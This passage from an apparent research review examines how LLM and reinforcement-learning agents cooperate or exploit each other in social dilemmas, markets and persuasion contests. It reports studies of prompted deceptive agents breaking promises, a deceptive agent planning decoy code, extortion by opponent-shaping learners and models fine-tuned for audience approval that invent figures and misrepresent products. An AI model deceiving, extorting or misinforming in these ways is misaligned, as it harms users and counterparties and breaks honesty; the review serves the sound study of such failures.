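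One selfish agent could still ruin a group. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, the Qwen agent finished with 9.52 units on average and the five Gemini agents with 9.16, whereas agents in all-Gemini groups finished with 20 each. Like the firm that raised its output to 60, Qwen greatly reduced its own earnings but still finished ahead of the others. It probably wasn't trying to beat them, because in games among its own copies it skipped the last contribution just as often when the group needed it as when it didn't.

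Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied better earners. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, Qwen spread most at all three risk levels they examined. At 90% risk, such a population would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a group of randomly chosen models.

In a population of 30 that still played in groups of six, Gemini took over almost completely at both 50% and 90% risk. The payoffs show why. A lone Qwen agent shares a group with only five of the 29 Gemini agents at a time. At 90% risk, the Gemini agents average

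(24 × 20 + 5 × 9.16) ÷ 29 = 18.1

which is far more than Qwen's 9.52. Even one extra agent makes a difference. With six Gemini agents and one Qwen, one Gemini agent always escapes Qwen's group, so the Gemini average is 11.0 and Qwen is already behind. At 10% risk, however, Qwen spread most in the larger population too, because missing the target costs little when a catastrophe is unlikely.

The two experiments varied different things, so these results need not contradict those of Willis and colleagues. Huynh and colleagues increased the number of agents being compared and kept the groups at six. Willis and colleagues increased the number of agents sharing a resource and kept the population at 512. When more agents are compared, an agent gains less by dragging down its own group, because most of the others are in different groups. When more agents share a resource, each one gets back less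 of what it contributes. In Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, about seven in eight of the other users were in a different group in any one game, so selfish users can't have spread mainly by making their own neighbors poorer. They must have earned more in total than prosocial users did.

Huynh and colleagues based their calculations on ten games for most conditions, and the winner sometimes changed when they weakened selection or removed one of the models. They mention an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) in which prompts became uncooperative when individual agents competed but stayed prosocial when whole groups competed.

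### Do people copy whatever earns more?

In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users know which model and attitude another user has chosen and the payoff that choice earns. They have no brand loyalty, can switch freely, and care only about payoffs. The researchers therefore treat the results as showing where selection pushes a population, not how quickly it gets there. If users reconsidered their choice once a month, 2,000 generations would take 167 years, although a population might settle much sooner.

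People copy success only some of the time. In 48% to 59% of their decisions, depending on what information they had, participants in the experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues chose whatever had earned the most among the choices they could see. Simulated players who chose at random did so 35% of the time. Participants were also more likely to copy when the difference in earnings was larger, as in the Fermi rule.

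Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that Vega-Redondo's result breaks down if firms' costs differ even slightly. But when they tested this with people, the zero-profit outcome was still a good predictor.

Language models can also do the copying. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a repeated donation game. The higher-earning half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those on GPT-4o. Without a comparison run in which survival was random, it is hard to know whether selection caused these changes or the models tended to rewrite strategies in one direction anyway.

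People may also stop copying the top earner when they notice that it leads to low profits. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had 72 people choose outputs in groups of two or three for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. For about the first 50 periods, players tended to copy the top earner and profits were low, as in shorter experiments. Then they began to match the average output of the others instead. Players could now expect the others to follow any change they made, so raising output was no longer profitable for long. In groups of two, the median profit rose from 24 in the first 50 periods to 69 in the last 400, almost the most they could earn. The median price rose from 14 to 107, so customers would have paid much more because of this cooperation.

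Groups of three improved much less, from a median profit of 17 to 27 when 49 was possible. Matching is likely to be even weaker in a group of 64, because one agent cutting back hardly changes the total the others see. For large groups, Willis and colleagues suggest adding reputations, ways to communicate or limits on what agents can do.

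## Talk, visible code, reputation and contracts

In the large groups where selfishness spread, agents could not talk to each other, identify free-riders or make binding agreements. Agents in a real market can often do some of this. A buying agent can question a supplier, look up how it treated earlier customers, or refuse to pay until the goods arrive.

### Messages between two players

Economists call promises "cheap talk" when making or breaking them has no direct effect on payoffs. Such promises should change nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting still gives a higher payoff. Over many rounds, though, players can compare what an opponent promised with what it did.

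In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, play 30-round matches with and without messages. Each intended move had a 10% chance of flipping. In matches with messages, each agent chose its move and then wrote one sentence, which its opponent read before the next round.

The agents had three personas. Neutral agents simply tried to earn points. The prompt for deceptive agents told them that they cared more about their own payoff than their opponent's and could consider misleading it. Benevolent agents cared about both payoffs equally and did not wish to deceive, but would defend themselves against exploitation. Each pairing of personas played 15 matches with messages and 15 without. The average payoffs per round were:

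| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral earns** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive earns** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent earns** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues don't state whether these figures come from the matches with messages, but they almost certainly do. Benevolent agents earn the most against every opponent, which fits the finding that they spread when agents can talk. Without messages, neutral agents usually won.

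If a third of the population has each persona, neutral agents average 1.91 points, deceptive ones 1.59 and benevolent ones 1.97, and the overall average is 1.82. After one generation of replicator dynamics, the deceptive share is

33.3% × 1.59 ÷ 1.82 = 29.1%

The neutral share rises to 34.9% and the benevolent share to 36.1%. Deceptive agents earn less than the other two types against every opponent, so their share keeps falling whatever the mix of types.

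To allow for luck, the researchers resampled their matches 2,000 times and checked which personas could resist invasion once everyone had them. With messages, a benevolent population could do so in 70% of the samples, and deceptive agents died out. Without messages, a neutral population could do so in 86% of the samples and a deceptive one in 26%. (Both can be true of the same sample.)

Messages helped mainly by getting agents to cooperate again after both had defected. In one match, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and in round 18 they did. After mutual defection, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation from 9% to 22%. Messages worked because neutral and benevolent agents almost always kept their promises. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their opponents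 stopped cooperating with them.

Even with messages, the benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only a third of rounds. Two benevolent agents playing each other earned 1.90 points each, compared with 2.33 for two neutral agents, so average scores would fall if benevolent agents replaced neutral ones. In a neutral population, a benevolent agent outscores the others by only 0.01 points a round, which is far too little to establish from 15 matches. The results show much more clearly that deceivers fail than that benevolent agents succeed.

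### Messages about a shared resource

Messages had the opposite effect in a game where four agents shared a supply of apples. In each round, an agent either harvests or cleans. Harvesters split the available apples and cleaners get none, but pollution destroys the supply if too few agents clean. Two cleaners a round are enough to prevent this. The table shows the average number of apples per round in groups with one deceptive agent.

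| The other three agents | Messages | Deceptive agent earns | Each other agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

The deceptive agent nearly doubled its earnings when it could send messages. It had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents cleaned more often than they did without messages, so there were more apples, but the deceptive agent took all of the extra apples and some that the others would otherwise have had.

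Deception would probably spread here. With messages, groups of neutral and benevolent agents averaged only about 2.1 apples per agent, so a lone deceiver earning over 7 would out-earn agents in those groups as well as its own. Deception would also keep its advantage as it became common, since a lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79 apples, compared with their 3.32.

The other agents could see who had harvested, but because cleaning benefits everyone, they could not stop cooperating with the deceiver alone, as a victim in the prisoner's dilemma can.

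Messages did protect the group from a free-rider that wasn't told to deceive. A neutral agent among three benevolent ones earned 4.03 apples without messages and 1.50 with them.

### Programs that read each other

If agents could read each other's code, they would not have to rely on promises. Suppose two players each submit a program that can read the other's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it earn 3 each, even in a single round. If one of them submits anything else, that player faces a defector and earns at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

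Cooperating only with identical code is a fragile rule, because renaming one variable makes two programs different. For *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that look for similar rather than identical code. Although the model wrote each program separately, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

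In the main experiment, three types of Kimi-K2 agents revised their programs after reading their opponent's previous program. All were told to maximize their score. The cooperative type was also told not to manipulate anyone, while the deceptive type was allowed to mislead its opponent, including through how it wrote its code. The plain payoff maximizer had no instructions about honesty.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied replicator dynamics to the payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, so which type won depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, plain maximizers took over from every starting mix.

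The Coin Game is also a social dilemma. Two players move around a small grid with red and blue coins, and each player owns one color. Any coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, but if a player takes a coin of the other's color, the other loses 2 points. Players who take only their own color gain 1 point per coin. If both take whatever is nearest, about half of the coins they collect belong to the other player, so for each coin that a player takes, it averages

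1 − ½ × 2 = 0

Cooperation survived in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the Coin Game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that tit-for-tat is cooperative and easy to program, whereas a good Coin Game program has to plan its movements. Programs did become simpler over time in the prisoner's dilemma and more complex in the Coin Game. This may explain why cooperative agents struggled in the Coin Game, but not why plain maximizers also beat deceptive ones. Perhaps disguising a program is wasted effort when the hard part is getting to the coins first.

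The disguises were not always good, either. One deceptive agent planned to write a decoy function that would look like a simple greedy rule, to hide a routine that predicted its opponent's next move. But the finished program had no decoy, and anyone reading the code could find the routine.

Models are fairly good at reading such programs. OpenAI's o4-mini was given 239 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and judged whether each would keep cooperating with a cooperator for ten rounds. It was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers had scrambled all the names in the code. But nobody had written these strategies to mislead a reader.

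It is hard to tell how much visible code contributed to the results. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round of revisions and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play. The study also had no comparison with hidden code, so repeated play alone may have sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Few real agents are this transparent. A language model's behavior depends on billions of parameters that nobody can read like a short program, and an owner can change the prompt after showing it to someone.

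### Reputation among strangers

An agent that deals with a supplier only once can't retaliate, but later customers can, if they know what the supplier did. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, designed their donation game so that no two agents met twice. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, each donor chose how much to give a recipient, who received double that amount. The donor could see what the recipient had last given, what the agent who received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

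In theory, agents can keep free-riders out by refusing to give to those with bad records. If a gift costs the donor *c* and is worth *b* to the recipient, and donors know a recipient's record with probability *q*, this works when

q × b > c

Gifts double in this game, so donors need to know the record more than half the time.

A short record can be misleading, however. An agent that refuses to give to a known free-rider looks like a free-rider to anyone who sees only its last move. If others punish it for that, agents will learn to give to everyone, and free-riders will do well again. Knowing whom the agent refused helps. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record from three steps to one, cooperation grew less among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and stopped growing among those on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

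Even with the full record, cooperation took hold in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, first-generation agents donated an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This looks like a tipping point, similar to the minimum share of tit-for-tat players needed to outgrow defectors, although five runs are too few to be sure.

Selection probably explains only part of why cooperation grew among Claude agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. It favored more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Claude's newcomers were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. The models' own tendencies when rewriting advice therefore contributed to both trends.

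Reputation is more powerful when agents can choose their partners, which the agents who kept cleaning for a deceptive harvester could not do. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues (2025) in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% once agents could cut their links to defectors.

### Paying to punish

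Agents can also single out a free-rider by punishing it, but punishment uses up resources. Vallinder and Hughes tested a version of their donation game in which donors could spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters and finished somewhat richer than without the option. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and finished much poorer than without it.

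In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents decide whether to be subject to punishment. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the program multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. At the start of every round, each agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

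Punishment on this scale could deter free-riding. If all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, one that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains

20 − 20 × 1.6 ÷ 7 = 15.4

It loses 18 tokens if the other six each spend one to punish it, but each of the six has an incentive to leave the punishing to the others.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Earned per round |
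|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The two o1 models often avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little. One explanation from o1-mini was that nothing in the other group enforced cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximize its payoff. But o1-mini agents earned about 40 tokens, which is what they would have had if nobody had ever contributed. Free-riding worked poorly in a group made up entirely of free-riders, though the experiment doesn't show how a free-rider would have done among Llama agents.

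The cooperative groups hardly used punishment. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. It is therefore unclear whether the Llama agents kept contributing because of the threat of punishment or would have done so anyway.

Newer results give little reason to rely on agents punishing each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the option to punish lowered contributions in four of nine models, although it raises them in groups of people. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most, but falling contributions also give agents more reason to punish, so either could have caused the other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), small models tended to punish the agents who contributed more.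 The researchers say this finding needs replication.

### Why a contract works when a promise doesn't

A binding contract changes what an agent earns by defecting. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates receives 3 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one does, the defector's 5 points become 2 and the cooperator's 0 become 3. Each player's own payoffs are now:

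| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 3 |
| **You defect** | 2 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, even for an agent that cares only about its own points. Any payment above 2 has this effect. A promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, so breaking it still earns 5 points instead of 3.

Selfish players also have a reason to sign. If the contract takes effect only when both accept it, they each get 3 points by signing, but only 1 if either refuses, because they then play the original game and both defect.

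A mediator achieves something similar without payments. Players can let it move for them, and they know its rule in advance. If both delegate, it cooperates for both, but if only one does, it defects for that player. Nobody can therefore exploit a player who delegates. A player who stays out when the other delegates faces a defector and earns at most 1.

### Comparing the arrangements

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played each other in all combinations in four social dilemmas and were told to maximize their own points. For contracts and mediators, the agents proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. The researchers then used replicator dynamics to see what would happen if users switched to models that earned more.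 In the table, 0% means that agents earned what they would get if everyone defected, and 100% means that they earned what they would get if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with a longer record that includes partners' past partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Changing partners, with each partner's own record | 32% | Not measured |
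| Same partner every round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any arrangement, nearly all the models defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The difference that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found between reasoning models and others therefore seems to have disappeared, at least when agents are told to pursue their own score.

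Contracts worked best in the mixed population. Mediators came second, mostly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them. After selection, there was almost no difference between the two.

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, even though agents could see each other's records. The drop varied by game. Agents that could see their partners' own records achieved 67% of the possible gain in a game about trusting someone with an investment, but only 4% in one where two sellers undercut each other. One reason for the poor results is that the models did not reward cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet. The longer record didn't help either, unlike in Vallinder and Hughes's study, though the difference between 32% and 23% could be chance.

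Selection for individual payoff strengthened cooperation under every arrangement for which Tewolde and colleagues could measure the effect, and weakened it when there was no arrangement. Without an arrangement, for example, GPT-4o became less common because it cooperated with models that defected. It also became less common under contracts, but this time as one of the models that still sometimes defected. The same rule for copying successful agents can thus remove either cooperators or defectors, depending on what the agents can enforce.

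These results come from selection among six ready-made models, so it could reach nearly 100% just by dropping the models that used an arrangement badly. None of the six had been built to exploit contracts. Contracts can still produce unequal results. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. The averages varied a lot between repetitions, so a few lopsided contracts may account for them. But an agent that persuades others to accept bad terms could exploit them without breaking any agreement.

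### Agents that try to break the system

Ng and Shen tested similar arrangements against hostile agents. In their simulated market, 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. Agents could always send messages. The researchers added one arrangement at a time, such as reputation scores, contracts, costly sanctions or a way to file complaints. Over the course of 200 rounds, they introduced up to 16 agents that followed simple hostile rules.

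A mediator that carried out trades for both sides worked best. The researchers then replaced the simple attackers with language models and improved the attackers' prompts over six versions. The most effective version reduced honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, but the market never collapsed. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that preventing defection works better than punishing it, and reports supporting results of its own.

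In both CoopEval and this market, the simulation software enforced every agreement automatically. Real agents would need someone to notice a breach and a court, payment service or trading platform to enforce the agreement. Contracts also leave things out. A supply contract can fix the price of a shipment without covering lies told during the negotiation. According to Ng and Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what selfish agents achieve and the best collective outcome.

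Better enforcement can harm those outside the agreement. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could also help agents collude. For example, rival sellers whose price agreements keep breaking down would benefit from a mediator that enforced them, but their customers would pay higher prices.

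## Agents trained to beat their rivals

Contracts and reputations change what an agent can gain by cheating, but training changes the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earned a high reward.

Selection can make ruthless agents more common only if some already exist. Training, however, can make even a single peaceful agent ruthless if it occasionally tries something ruthless and earns more as a result. The developer only needs to reward the success, not the ruthless act itself.

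### Fighting over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering. The agents move around a small grid and get 1 point for every apple they collect. New apples appear after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

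Both agents started by moving at random and trained for 40 million steps, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. The agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or when two hits removed a rival for a long time, and they fired less when apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in how often an agent fired were almost always increases.

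Leibo and colleagues then matched agents from the harsh settings with agents from the plentiful ones to see whether aggressive agents did better. Most of the games that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent did better by being aggressive against either kind of rival. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had any.

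Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf catches the prey, every wolf nearby gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. More capable agents may therefore not be more ruthless in general.

Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behavior is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In both games, a larger network helped agents learn the harder behavior, which was ruthless in one game and cooperative in the other. Something similar may apply to language-model agents. Lying to a supplier takes one sentence, whereas sabotaging a rival's software takes skill, so greater capability might increase sabotage more than lying.

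Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive in Gathering, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Agents that learned from a longer record of past play were less aggressive, because practice helped them dodge the beam more than it helped them aim.

### Learning how a rival learns

Leibo and colleagues' agents did not account for their rival's learning. An agent that does can try to influence what the rival learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called LOLA.

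An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts its parameters to raise its payoff against the rival as the rival is now:

naive learner: increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

LOLA: increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters, V₁ is the first agent's expected payoff and Δθ₂ is the rival's next learning step. That step depends partly on θ₁, because the rival learns from how the first agent treats it. If the first agent punishes defection, for example, the rival's next step will move it towards cooperation. LOLA accounts for this effect when it adjusts θ₁.

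Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs are losses. Each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Two naive learners each lost 1.98 points a round, which means they defected nearly all the time. Two LOLA agents each lost 1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat.

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, developed a method called M-FOS that looks much further. It treats each whole match as a single move in a larger game. After every match the rival learns from what happened, and M-FOS chooses a strategy for the next one, aiming for the best total over 100 matches. Lu and colleagues trained each method against the others, with these results:

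| First agent | Second agent | First loses per round | Second loses per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | 1.30 | 1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 0.51 | 2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 0.73 | 2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 1.01 | 1.01 |

LOLA outscored the naive learner, but the naive learner also did better than it would have against another naive learner. M-FOS exploited the naive learner much more ruthlessly. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between extortion and plain defection. The naive learner changed only a little after each match, so it always adapted too late. It lost more than 2 points a round, when always defecting would have lost it at most 2. Against a rival that always found the best reply, M-FOS learned something close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy.

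The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues tried two methods of training M-FOS and reported the better one for each rival. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA both lost about 1 point a round, so neither exploited the other.

Two M-FOS agents mostly learned to play tit-for-tat with each other. Agents that learn independently often reach different outcomes depending on where they start, so Lu and colleagues first paired M-FOS with naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. The pattern was similar in the Coin Game, where a player loses 2 points each time the other player takes one of its coins. M-FOS earned 44 points against an ordinary learner, which lost 25, but two M-FOS agents earned about 21 each.

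Whether shaping leads to extortion or reciprocity therefore depends on whom the agent is trying to shape. If people copied whichever learning method did better, M-FOS would spread by exploiting naive learners. Against a naive learner, M-FOS loses 0.51 while another naive learner loses 1.98. Against an M-FOS agent, M-FOS loses 1.01 while a naive learner loses 2.14. Once the naive learners had gone, the remaining agents would cooperate and lose about half as much as the original population did. But Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for each kind of rival, so this would only work if agents could tell which kind they were facing.

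Shaping can also go wrong when each side expects the other to give way. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight wins 1 point from a driver who swerves, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. Two LOLA agents lost an average of 85.96 points each. Gains and losses cancel out in every other outcome, so the agents must have crashed about 86% of the time. LOLA models its rival as a naive learner, and *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant".

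### How extortion could lead to cooperation

LOLA and M-FOS are specialized methods, but Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that agents can learn to cooperate through more ordinary training if they meet a wide enough variety of opponents.

The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, which paid 1 point each for mutual cooperation and nothing for mutual defection. A lone defector got 2 points, and the cooperator it exploited lost 1. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. In the end, the learning agents cooperated with each other.

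Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps and tested each one. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. Because these varied so much, the agent learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a match and switch to the best reply, without any further change to its parameters.

An agent that always looks for the best reply can be extorted. Weis and colleagues stopped training one such agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to make cooperation the first agent's best reply while keeping more of the gains for itself.

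The researchers then trained two agents that had learned extortion against each other. Each made cooperation more rewarding for the other than defection, so both began to cooperate more within a match. Cooperating earned them more points, so training reinforced it. Training with mixed opponents combines all these steps, since playing against fixed strategies keeps the agents adaptable, and their adaptability gives other learners a reason to try extortion.

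These agents could still adapt, and both did better by giving in. The earlier result, that two extortioners do no better than two defectors, applies to fixed strategies that never give in, so the two findings don't conflict. Hilbe and colleagues found something similar in simulated evolution, where extortion did not last but helped cooperation begin.

The comparison runs support the explanation. The agents learned to defect when Weis and colleagues left out the fixed strategies, and also when they were told at the start which opponent they faced. An agent with that information doesn't need to work out its opponent's strategy during the match, so a rival has less opportunity to influence it.

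Weis and colleagues used two learning methods, and with the more standard one, some pairs of extorting agents began to cooperate but then returned to defection. They also used small networks and a single two-player game, so it is unclear whether language models would behave the same way. Still, the results suggest that a developer could unintentionally make an agent ruthless by training it against only one other learning agent, and that more varied opponents might prevent this.

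### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over an audience. The title refers to a model achieving competitive success by sacrificing alignment, which here means things like honesty and avoiding harm.

The models were tested on three writing tasks. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for an electronics product listed on Amazon. In the election task, it wrote a campaign statement based on the biography of a congressional candidate. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. In each task, the model was instructed to write persuasively but stay true to its source. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

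GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters. One of the sample characters is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts about them and chose one.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two versions of a message and learned to imitate the one most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning that came before it. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict what the audience members had thought of both versions.

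The next table shows how well the trained models did against their own untrained versions, in percentage points above an even 50% split.

| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.08 | +0.52 | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Elections | +2.41 | +3.04 | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Social media | +5.44 | +7.51 | +2.82 | +2.43 |

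El and Zou then had GPT-4o check every test message for misconduct. These are the percentages of messages it flagged:

| | Qwen before | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
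| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Misconduct rose everywhere except in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell. In one sales pitch, a model trained with text feedback described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, the model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

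In their abstract, El and Zou report that sales rose 6.3% with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, vote share rose 4.9% with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and social media engagement rose 7.5% with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which misrepresented products 5.7% more often, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's votes with Qwen's misconduct. The gains are in percentage points, but the rises in misconduct are relative to a low starting rate. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

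### Did deceit win the audience over?

Each task had 1,024 test messages, so some of these rises amount to only a few messages. Qwen misrepresented about 9 products before training and 15 after rejection fine-tuning, a difference that could easily be chance. The two clearest changes are in social media disinformation, where Qwen's count rose from about 17 posts to 49 with text feedback, and Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. Nearly all the other figures rose slightly, which is some evidence of a general effect, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because both trained versions of a model are compared with the same starting figure.

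El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Averaged over models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, much as before. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

Deceit cannot explain most of Llama's gain in sales. Training with text feedback raised Llama's win rate by 5.93 points, and GPT-4o flagged 2.60% of the trained model's pitches as misleading. Even if every flagged pitch won only because it was misleading, more than half of the gain would have to come from something else, such as livelier writing.

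Imitating winners should at most double the rate of invented figures in Qwen's social media posts, because the winning version of a post can contain one only if at least one of the two versions did. Doubling would bring the rate to 3.3%, but it reached 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% with text feedback. Chance may account for some of the excess. The audience may also have liked posts with exact figures, and Qwen may have learned to include figures without learning to check them.

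El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version, but not with a copy trained on randomly chosen messages. That second comparison would be useful because fine-tuning a model on its own text might make it less careful whichever messages it imitates. Pilgrim and colleagues could rule out this kind of explanation in their simulated market because they also ran it with agents replaced at random.

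The measures of misconduct are rough too. GPT-4o labeled a message "disinformation" if it contained numbers that were not in the source. This test catches a changed death toll but misses a false statement without numbers, and it would flag a correct figure that came from the writing model's training rather than the source. For "populism", GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be deceptive. El and Zou checked 20 verdicts of each kind by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. But when only 1% or 2% of messages are at fault, even rare false alarms can distort the rate, and 20 examples are too few to measure how often they occur.

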